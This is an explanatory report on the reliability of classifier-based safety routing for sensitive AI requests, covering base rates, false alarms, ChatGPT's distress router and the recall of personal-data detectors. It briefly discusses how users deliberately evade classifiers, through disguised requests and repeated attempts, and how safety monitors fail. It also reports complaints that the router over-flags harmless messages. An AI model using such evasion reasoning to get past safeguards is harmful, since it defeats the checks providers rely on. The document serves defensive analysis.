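# How reliable is classifier-based routing as a safety control for sensitive AI requests?

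## What is classifier-based routing, and what counts as a failure?

Classifier-based routing is a method of choosing which AI model answers a request. An organisation that uses several language models puts a gateway in front of them, a software layer that every request should pass through first. Within the gateway, a router picks the model using a classifier, usually a small AI model that sorts text into categories and gives each classification a score. Many routers are cost routers, which save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In safety routing, the router picks the model according to how sensitive or risky the classifier rates the request.

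### The path of one request

*Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* (2025), from the software company Red Hat, describes a working design for a router from the open-source vLLM Semantic Router project. The router is intended partly for organisations that combine models on their own machines with public ones. An employee at such an organisation might ask for help with an account and type in a credit card number.

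Envoy, a program that directs network traffic, receives the request and passes it to the router. The router collects all the user's messages and the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application adds). Other gateways collect more or less text. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026), a routing design for banks and other regulated firms, cuts off the classifier's input after 128 tokens (word fragments), or roughly a hundred English words.

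Red Hat's classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model, trained further to find personal data (PII), meaning information that identifies a person, such as a name, account number or health record. For each possible item of PII, it reports a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The router compares that score with a threshold, which the sample configuration sets at 0.7. At that setting, the router would count a card number with a score of 0.95 as found but ignore a possible surname with a score of 0.6.

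A policy then decides where to send the request, based on what the classifier found. In Red Hat's design, each model has a list of the types of personal data it may receive. The router excludes every model whose list doesn't cover the data found, then picks the best remaining model for the topic. Red Hat writes that requests with personal data go to internally hosted models, but in its worked example, the message with the card number gets a refusal and a request to remove the sensitive information. Rerouting requires a model that may receive the data, and none of the three models in the sample configuration may receive card numbers, which would explain the refusal.

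Policies can be much more elaborate. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that combines thirteen types of signal using rules built from "and", "or" and "not". The signals range from keyword matches, which take under a millisecond, to neural classifiers, which take 10 to 120 milliseconds. One rule can restrict private requests to models on the organisation's premises. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the same project, adds different actions for different hazards. The router might block a prompt that violates privacy, send one that invites misinformation to a more factually accurate model, and only record a request for specialised advice.

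Finally, the gateway logs the decision. The LLM Semantic Router's documentation lists dashboards, running statistics and traces of routing decisions. Operators need these records to find mistakes afterwards. But the log is itself sensitive. If only private requests go to the local model, an entry showing that the local model answered reveals that the request was private. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) describes this risk and cites earlier work in which an observer of encrypted network traffic could tell which model had served a request without seeing any log.

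### Three uses, and three meanings of "safer"

Organisations use safety routing for three rather different purposes:

- Keeping private data on a local model: a clerk's question that contains a customer's account number goes to a model on the bank's own servers.
- Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model: a request for a working attack on a piece of software goes to a model that is worse at writing one.
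- Sending distressed users to a more careful model: a message that shows signs of acute distress goes to a model that reasons for longer before it replies.

For private data, whether a model is "safer" depends on where it runs and who can read the data it receives. The model's ability affects the quality of the answer but has little effect on safety in this sense.

For dangerous requests, the purpose of routing is to have a less capable model answer, and it doesn't matter where that model runs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer requests that its classifiers flagged in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose Claude Opus 5 as the fallback model in biology because it has less biological capability and so cannot help a malicious user as much.

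For a distressed user, the model's behavior matters most. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI's reason was that such models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The reasoning model may well be more capable than the one the user chose, so it would be a poor fallback for someone who wants help with a cyberattack. A small local model, which is ideal for a request containing an account number, might handle a person in crisis badly. Whether a fallback model is "safe" therefore depends on which of these dangers it is meant to reduce.

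### Rerouting, redacting and refusing

Rerouting is one of several ways a gateway can respond when it finds something sensitive. An earlier description by Red Hat (2025) lists three options for personal data: redirect, redact or reject.

Redaction removes or masks the sensitive words and sends the rest to the model the user wanted. It has to find every sensitive item, whereas a router that keeps the whole request local needs to find only one. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared the two approaches. On a test set of prose full of personal data, redaction let through no email addresses or phone numbers, but it leaked 12.3% of personal names and 25.9% of organisation names. Requests that stayed on the local model leaked nothing, because they were never sent to the cloud. That result excludes 28 of the 500 requests in the set, which the router sent to the cloud because it sorted requests by difficulty.

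When a classifier flags a harmless question, rerouting it is usually better for the user than refusing it, because the user still gets a reply, though it may be weaker or slower. Anthropic calls a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Because these mistakes do less harm, a provider can be more cautious and add a safety margin, which means flagging some requests it believes are harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past.

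The advantage shrinks in some circumstances. If only the stronger model can do the task, an answer from the weaker one may be of little use. The fallback model may have its own classifiers and refuse as well. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that when the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. ChatGPT's safety router instead works message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

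Rerouting is also more lenient when the classifier is right. Someone with bad intentions still gets an answer from a fairly capable model unless that model declines, so rerouting suits only requests where the fallback model's help is tolerable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of rerouting them. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds a flagged request for an additional check and may offer a retry on a weaker model, but the user decides whether to switch.

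### How to count the errors

A classifier can fail by not flagging a sensitive request (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Recall is the share of sensitive requests that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are sensitive.

The threshold determines how many errors of each kind occur. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for machine-learning students, explains this with a spam filter. The model gives each email a probability of being spam, and somebody chooses the probability above which an email goes into the spam folder. The table uses invented numbers to apply the same idea to 1,000 requests, of which 100 are sensitive and 900 harmless.

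| Threshold | Sensitive and flagged | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 70% | 1% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 98% | 20% | 35% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 135 requests, 90 of them correctly. Recall is 90 out of 100, the false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, and precision is 90 out of 135. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 prevents 20 misses and adds 36 false alarms, less than two for each miss prevented. The next step down prevents only 8 more misses and adds 135 false alarms, about 17 for each. Whether preventing those misses justifies the extra false alarms depends on how harmful a miss is, which the classifier doesn't measure. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are sensitive (10% here), and it falls when sensitive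 requests are rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a classifier's reliability. In Google's example, a class appears 1% of the time, so a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. Dey reports 99.2% accuracy for the ComplianceGate classifier, but the accompanying claim of "near-perfect" recall on personal data is more relevant to privacy.

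Some providers say which error they prefer. In its February 2026 system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes a first classifier that picks out anything related to cybersecurity, with its threshold set for a recall of at least 90%. A second, slower classifier then looks for risky content. On user prompts OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the second classifier had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%, so more than six in ten of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous interactions. It uses the system's output partly to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models.

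Designs also differ in what they do when the classifier is unsure. Red Hat's configuration ignores personal data that scores below the threshold, so uncertainty makes a request more likely to go through. Dey's system instead sends a request to the most restricted local model when the classifier's confidence in its chosen label is below 80%. Raising the threshold therefore makes Dey's system stricter but Red Hat's laxer. Dey's rule doesn't help when the classifier is confident but wrong, and Dey acknowledges that such an error could send personal data outside the jurisdiction where the law requires it to stay.

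### Four kinds of failure

Misses and false alarms are classifier errors. A routing system can also fail when its classifier makes no error, as the example of the employee with the card number can illustrate.

In a miss, the classifier gives a request containing a card number a score of 0.6, which is too low to flag it, so the request goes to an outside provider. In a false alarm, the classifier mistakes a sixteen-digit part number for a card number, so a question about spare parts goes to a weaker local model.

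A coverage gap is traffic that never passes through the classifier. An employee might use a chatbot on a private phone, outside the gateway. Part of a request can also go unclassified. If the classifier processes only the first 128 tokens, it never scores a card number at the end of a long pasted letter.

In the remaining kind of failure, the classifier flags a request correctly, but the router sends it to an unsuitable model. For example, the classifier finds the card number, but the router sends it to an external model because an administrator mistakenly listed that model as allowed to receive such numbers. The equivalent for dangerous requests is a fallback model that is itself capable enough to do the harm. A suitable model choice can also become unsuitable as models improve. Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer biology questions without any fallback, but its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable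 in biology, so dual-use requests to Opus 5.5 in areas such as virology fall back to Opus 5.

Moving the threshold changes the number of misses and false alarms but does not affect the other two failures. Recall usually doesn't reveal them either, because testers calculate it only from requests the classifier has read and don't check what happens after a request is flagged. A gateway could therefore let sensitive requests through every day even if its classifier had perfect recall.

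### Accidents and deliberate evasion

Misses and coverage gaps can each happen by accident or through deliberate evasion. A miss is accidental when nobody is trying to get past the classifier, such as when it fails to recognise an unusual surname or an account number that a customer writes in an unexpected format. Deliberate evasion happens when someone words or encodes a request so that the classifier will not recognise it. Anthropic expects this in biology, where it says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

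With private data, failures are mostly accidental, because the clerk with the account number does not want to leak it. The same is probably true of requests from users in distress, although a user who dislikes the more careful model has some reason to avoid it. With dangerous requests, the users who matter most are those who will try to evade the routing.

Recall measured on a fair sample of ordinary traffic gives a reasonable forecast of accidental misses, as long as the traffic stays similar. It is a much weaker guide to misses when an opponent can try again. If a classifier caught 90% of disguised requests and each attempt were independent, a person who made ten attempts would get at least one through about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the person can learn from every flag and the provider can watch for repeated attempts. For example, OpenAI warns organisations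 whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

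## When sensitive requests are rare, how many flags are wrong?

If sensitive requests are rare enough, most flags are wrong even when the classifier seldom makes a mistake. Harmless requests are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small percentage of them can produce more flags than correctly flagging a large percentage of the sensitive ones.

### The formula

Precision depends on the recall r, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. Suppose N requests arrive. Of these, pN are sensitive, and the classifier flags rpN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N are harmless, and the classifier flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

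precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The classifier in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, had a precision of 67% at a base rate of 10%. If the base rate falls to 1% and the classifier stays the same, precision drops to 15%.

Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives a version that is easier to use for rough estimates:

correct flags / false alarms = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

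When p is small, the last term is almost equal to p, so at least half the flags are right only if f is no higher than about r × p. If one request in 10,000 is sensitive, the classifier must flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,000, even with perfect recall. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio of correct flags to false alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by a hundred.

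### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic application of this arithmetic to computer security. An intrusion detection system monitors network activity and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

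Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions is right in 58% of its alarms. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are right.

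He concludes that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The false-alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions the operator expects to find. In this example, even a rate of 0.1% of harmless events means 50 false alarms for each intrusion. Several detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to what he required.

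The argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments with security staff, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. He acknowledges that his base rate was also an assumption. The formula holds for any base rate, but the requirement of 1 in 100,000 applies only to an installation like the one he imagined.

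### ChatGPT's safety router

ChatGPT's safety router is a useful example because OpenAI has published an estimate of how common some sensitive messages are. When OpenAI announced the router in early September 2025, it gave acute distress as an example of a trigger. By the end of the month, when testing had begun, it was describing a broader purpose. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it was not entirely clear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

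According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The router then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting.

OpenAI then published prevalence figures on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%.

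OpenAI did not publish the router's recall or false-alarm rate, so the table below uses an assumed recall of 95% and three assumed false-alarm rates. A flag counts as correct only if the message shows signs of suicidal thinking. The base rate is OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show such signs.

| False-alarm rate | Caught per million messages | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
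| 1% | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 475 | 25 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 475 | 25 | about 100 | 83% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the router makes about 21 false alarms for every message it correctly flags. Perfect recall would also catch the 25 missed messages but raise precision only to 4.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about two in three flags are still wrong.

In every row, only about one in 40,000 of the messages the router doesn't flag shows signs of suicidal thinking. That rate is low mostly because such messages are rare. Even if the router never flagged anything, the figure would be only one in 2,000.

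Some of the requests that providers most want to catch are probably much rarer. Suppose one request in a million is sensitive, recall is still 95% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Out of a billion requests, the classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 sensitive ones and flags about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

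### What users objected to

Users complained about both which messages the router flagged and how it switched models. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that paying customers could not turn the router off and found it hard to tell when it had switched models. One user wrote that the menu for choosing a model was "now basically UI theater". Users could make this complaint even about a router that made no errors, because they may object to losing their chosen model even when the message is sensitive.

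Other complaints concerned apparent false alarms. According to the technology news site The Decoder, users at OpenAI's Reddit question-and-answer session about its GPT-5.1 models said the router had reacted to venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent and fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons* games. Some neurodivergent users and people under stress said they used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or cope with daily life, and that the changes had made it harder to use.

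In the most detailed account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with the help of a language model. In two of them, Lex asked ChatGPT to condense an earlier reply. The plain request stayed with the chosen model, but the one that added praise and a pet name for ChatGPT went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex concluded that the router was reacting to emotional or personal language in general. The two exchanges fit that explanation, but 48 exchanges from one person cannot show how often the router flags harmless messages across ChatGPT.

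The number of complaints cannot show how often the router is wrong either. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the router would wrongly flag about 100,000 messages in every billion, enough to fill many discussion threads. The Decoder also notes that the people who post in OpenAI's Reddit forum are unusually engaged and technically skilled.

Some users can also face a high false-alarm rate even when the average is low. Suppose 2% of harmless messages are emotional, and the router flags 40% of those and none of the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.8%, but someone who often writes about their feelings loses the chosen model for 40% of those messages. The real figures are unknown, but such concentrated errors would explain why some users were rerouted constantly while most may never have noticed the router.

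Whether these flags were errors depends on what the router was meant to find. A message about a miserable day at work is a false alarm if the target is acute distress, but arguably a correct flag if the target is "sensitive and emotional topics". The broader target also has a higher base rate. If 2% of messages fit it, a router with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have 66% precision instead of 4.5%. A provider can therefore report much better precision by broadening the definition of a sensitive message, without treating any user differently.

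OpenAI has since published many measurements of how its models respond to distress, but they don't show how often the router's flags are wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers in a difficult mental-health test rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. That test scores the model's answers, not the router's ability to pick out the right messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later system that carries short safety notes from one conversation to another, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that builds up gradually. It also reports better answers but gives no rates of misses or false alarms.

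### Why precision on a balanced test set does not carry over

Developers often test a classifier on roughly equal numbers of sensitive and harmless examples. This is a sensible way to measure both kinds of error, since a random sample of 2,000 ChatGPT messages would contain, on average, only one with signs of suicidal thinking. But it makes the base rate 50%, and precision measured at that base rate is a very poor guide to precision on live traffic. The next table shows precision at four base rates for three classifiers, each with 95% recall.

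| False-alarm rate | Half of requests sensitive | 8% sensitive | 0.05% sensitive | One in a million sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 89% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 83% | 0.9% |

All three classifiers look excellent and nearly identical on the balanced set, but at a base rate of 0.05%, the best has about 18 times the precision of the worst.

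Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, because each is calculated within a single group and doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. A developer can measure both on a balanced set and put them into the formula with the base rate of live traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, makes this correction with a base rate of 8%. None of the monitors it tested combined a low enough miss rate with high enough precision for reliable use. The 8% is a stand-in taken from the share of user requests that are malicious, and it is 160 times OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thinking.

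*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. For each category of request, it multiplies the share that a model fails to refuse by the category's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A 1% failure rate therefore adds much more to the result in a common category than in a rare one.

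This correction works only if the test examples resemble live requests within each group. Axelsson suspected that test data were unrepresentative in an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. When the testers introduced new types of attack, detection rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. He conjectured that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A safety router's false-alarm rate could likewise look too low if its harmless test messages were mostly recipes and coding questions, with few angry, sad or affectionate ones. Tests can also overstate error rates. OpenAI deliberately fills its mental-health tests with hard cases and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

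A small test set also can't rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to make most flags wrong. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 0.05% of requests are sensitive and the classifier catches 95% of them, only 14% of its flags would be correct.

### Why small measurement errors matter so much

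The base rate is also hard to measure, because providers usually need a classifier to find rare messages before they can count them. OpenAI warns that small differences in its methods can significantly affect the numbers it reports, and it calls its figures an initial analysis that may change materially.

For example, suppose that 0.05% of messages are truly sensitive, and that an analyst counts them using a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags about 0.15% of all messages, three times the true share. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Suppose they assume a rate of 0.1% and are wrong by 0.05 percentage points. If the real rate is 0.15%, the corrected estimate is about 0.10%, twice the true share. If the real rate is 0.05%, the corrected estimate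 falls slightly below zero.

Errors in recall distort the estimate less than errors in the false-alarm rate, because recall applies only to the few sensitive messages, whereas the false-alarm rate applies to all the others. If the analyst believes recall is 95% when it is really 85%, the estimate is only about a tenth too low.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) ran into this problem when it used a classifier to sort reports of AI incidents into risk categories. In hand checks, precision ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst, where about 87 of every 100 incidents did not belong. The analysis adjusted the counts for these errors and gave the least reliable categories wide uncertainty ranges. All 323 hand checks concerned security incidents, so for incidents of harm caused by AI, the analysis had no measurement of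 precision and had to start by assuming that any value was equally likely.

### When wrong flags are tolerable

A safety router with low precision is still worthwhile if the harm that its correct flags prevent outweighs the harm that its false alarms cause. At a precision of 4.5%, each correct flag comes with about 21 false alarms. That ratio may be well worth accepting if a false alarm means a slightly slower or weaker answer and a correct flag gives a suicidal person a noticeably better one. OpenAI accepts this kind of tradeoff, writing that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives".

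This trade-off depends on the fallback model being better for a person in distress than the model it replaces. That advantage can shrink as ordinary models improve. The Decoder reported that OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models in December 2025 for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. This also ended the rerouting of distressed messages for those users. OpenAI justified ending it by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. The router stayed active for Plus and Pro subscribers.

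False alarms are a much greater burden when a person has to examine each flag. ChatGPT can alert parents if a teenager seems to be at risk of self-harm, and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that a small team of trained people reviews each case first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can name a friend or relative for the company to notify. Reviewers also check each of these notifications before it is sent, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

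Suppose each review takes five minutes. If OpenAI sent reviewers every flag from a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate, each million messages would produce 10,470 flags and more than 870 hours of work. At a rate of 0.01%, the work would fall to about 48 hours. Cases that justify calling a parent are presumably rarer than messages with any sign of suicidal thinking, so an even larger share of flags would be wrong at the same false-alarm rate. A provider with a small team therefore has good reason to set a high threshold for these alerts and accept more misses.

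A test by the non-profit Common Sense Media suggests that misses may be common. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the prompts produced two alerts, although psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline. These figures don't measure recall, because a message can justify showing a helpline number without justifying alerting a parent. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing happened before its family controls had fully launched and that linking a parent's account can take several hours. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. The results do not show whether a high threshold, the human reviewers or the linking process was responsible.

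Sanctioning users requires even more caution, since an innocent user could lose their account over a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding to an alarm.

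Waiting for more flags before acting can help a great deal if the classifier's errors on different requests are independent. Suppose one user in a million is malicious, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. After one flagged request, the chance that the user is malicious is about one in a thousand. With independent errors, a second flag in a row would raise it to 47%, and a third to more than 99%. But errors about the same person are rarely independent. A virologist's harmless questions resemble one another, so whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause more. A rule that suspends users after three flags could therefore suspend mostly specialists doing their ordinary work.

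## How often does a gateway miss private data by accident?

In published tests, the recall of personal-data detectors ranges from almost zero to more than 99%. The range is wide because the tests use different kinds of text, cover different kinds of data and count errors differently. Detectors do well on email addresses and card numbers in their usual formats. They do much worse on health details, unusual names and confidential facts that contain no identifier, even when nobody is trying to disguise them.

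Missed private data is harder to correct than a miss in other uses of safety routing. If a classifier fails to flag a request for help with a cyberattack, a second check can still block the answer, but no later check can retrieve a customer's account number once a gateway has sent it to an outside provider. *LLM-Redactor* points out that the provider may log the prompt, keep it, train a model on it or hand it over in legal proceedings. A contract can forbid some of this, but the organisation then depends on the provider to comply. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, takes the strict view that any secret in an outgoing request is a breach, whatever the provider does with it.

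### Four detection methods

The simplest detectors search for patterns, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. Many also verify a checksum. For a card number, the program doubles every second digit, starting with the second-to-last, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It adds up all the digits and checks that the total is a multiple of ten. A random sixteen-digit part number passes one time in ten, so the checksum prevents about 90% of such false alarms. But it also makes the detector miss a real card number with one mistyped digit, even though the text still reveals the other fifteen.

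US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so rule-based tools often look for nearby words such as "SSN" to help identify them and other ambiguous numbers. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) also builds this technique into its definitions of personal data. Patterns can find only formats that someone has written a rule for. On *LLM-Redactor*'s prose test, patterns alone let through all or part of 81% of the sensitive items, including every personal name and postal address.

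Named-entity recognition is better suited to names. A model trained on labelled text marks words as people, places or organisations based on the surrounding words. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines this method with patterns. Adding it in *LLM-Redactor* cut the leaks from 81% to 15%. Most of the remaining leaks were names, especially company names that look like ordinary words.

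*Hardening x402* (2026), which uses Presidio to filter payment data, warns that Presidio's detection scores are not probabilities. A pattern match gets a fixed score of 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum, while a name's score comes from the recognition model. A threshold of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that each flagged item has at least a 70% chance of being personal data.

A third kind of detector is a fine-tuned encoder, a small language model that processes the whole text at once and outputs labels instead of a written reply. Red Hat's BERT classifier and Dey's classifier both work this way. Hsu and Berlin's encoder first decides which of 12 kinds of identifier a text contains and then marks the exact words. Encoders can learn from context, but they tend to fail on text unlike their training examples. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter, an encoder-like detector it released, on text from a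 specialised field. A small amount of extra training raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 54% to 96%.

The fourth method is to ask a general language model whether a text contains anything sensitive. Such a model can recognise a medical condition or a half-written account number without a specific rule, but it is slower and more expensive, and a small model may perform very badly. In *When an SLM Routes Every Request, PII Recall Drops to Zero*, Sabnis (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters route 60 prompts. It sent none of them to the personal-data detector, and its output described a credit card number as not sensitive. This tiny test, published on a software vendor's blog, shows only that one small model without special training failed. *Ministral 3B PII Preview*, the documentation for a small model trained specifically to find personal data, reports a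 recall of 86% on 1,000 samples.

Where the detector runs also matters, because a gateway that uses a cloud detector sends the data out before checking whether it should. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that cloud detection services, such as those from Amazon and Google, have to receive the text before they can inspect it. The same is true of a language model in the cloud.

### A guarantee that depends on recall

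In the ComplianceGate paper, a classifier labels each query before any language model processes it. The six labels combine three levels of difficulty with the presence or absence of personal data, and queries labelled as containing personal data go to local models. Dey boldly describes this routing as "eliminating data residency violations by design". Such violations are breaches of laws that require data to stay in a particular country or region.

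The design guarantees only that a query labelled as personal data goes to a local model, so the number of violations depends mostly on recall. Dey reports recall of about 100% but gives neither an exact figure nor the size of the test set. The classifier's high overall accuracy doesn't measure how often it misses personal data, because some of its errors may be in judging a query's difficulty, which doesn't affect privacy.

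The paper's main experiment used 600 queries, but it measured speed and cost. The queries were banking questions, comparisons and design tasks. They all ran in a single Amazon data-centre region, so the experiment couldn't show whether personal data stayed within a border. Average query lengths ranged from 14 to 33 tokens, far below the 128-token limit at which the classifier truncates its input.

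Even excellent recall would leave some violations. Dey's cost example assumes a million queries a month. If 10% of them contained personal data and recall were 99.5%, the router would misroute 500 private queries a month. At 99.9% recall, it would still misroute 100.

In *supra-ko-pii-router*, atonlee reports more informative figures for a Korean routing model. The model had a recall of 99.3% on 401 sentences with personal data, which means it missed three, and it flagged 13 of 201 harmless sentences. This suggests that a specialised router can do very well on short text in its own language. But the developer wrote the test, and 401 sentences are too few to tell a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

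### Perfect on personal secrets, poor on server logs

Langiu's Privacy Guard uses a local language model to shorten each prompt and remove secrets before the rest goes to the cloud. Riskier requests are supposed to go to a more trusted model instead. The main test used 1,000 artificial prompts containing 3,250 secrets. Some prompts were concise, while others imitated a user pasting in a whole document. The secrets were personal, such as National Insurance numbers and medical data, or institutional, such as encryption keys and computers' network addresses.

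A model with 7 billion parameters removed every personal secret, a result the paper's abstract highlights, and every institutional secret in the concise prompts. But it let through 420 of the 1,250 institutional secrets in long server logs, or 33.6%. The leak rate across all 3,250 secrets was 12.9%, which would badly understate the risk for an organisation whose staff mostly paste in logs.

Langiu attributes the leaks to language models' tendency to overlook details in the middle of long texts. Length alone can't explain them, since the model leaked no personal secrets from long prompts. The kind of secret probably matters too, because an encryption key in a server log is one string of random characters among many, whereas a medical detail stands out.

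The perfect result on personal secrets may also be fragile. In an earlier run with 40 prompts, a version of the same model leaked at least one secret from every prompt, including those with personal secrets. Langiu repeated the test on different hardware and software to find out whether the set-up had affected the result. The different results suggest that an organisation should test the exact set-up it plans to use.

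Using a larger model did not reliably reduce leaks. One with 30 billion parameters leaked 54% of the secrets in 50 of the hardest logs, while one with 70 billion leaked 3 out of 250, or 1.2%. Langiu recommends running a pattern-based scanner before the language model. This makes sense for keys with a recognisable format, but a scanner will also miss secrets it has no rule for.

### What comparative tests found

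The broadest recent comparison, *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), tested five detectors on 1,000 artificial records, 40 in each of 25 languages. It defined a group of especially sensitive facts, including religion, health, ethnicity, criminal offences and date of birth.

| Detector | Method | Recall on the most sensitive facts | F1 on all personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and named-entity recognition | 7% | 20% |
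| GLiNER | Entity recognition with adjustable categories | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Fine-tuned classifier | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 74% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 77% | 64% |

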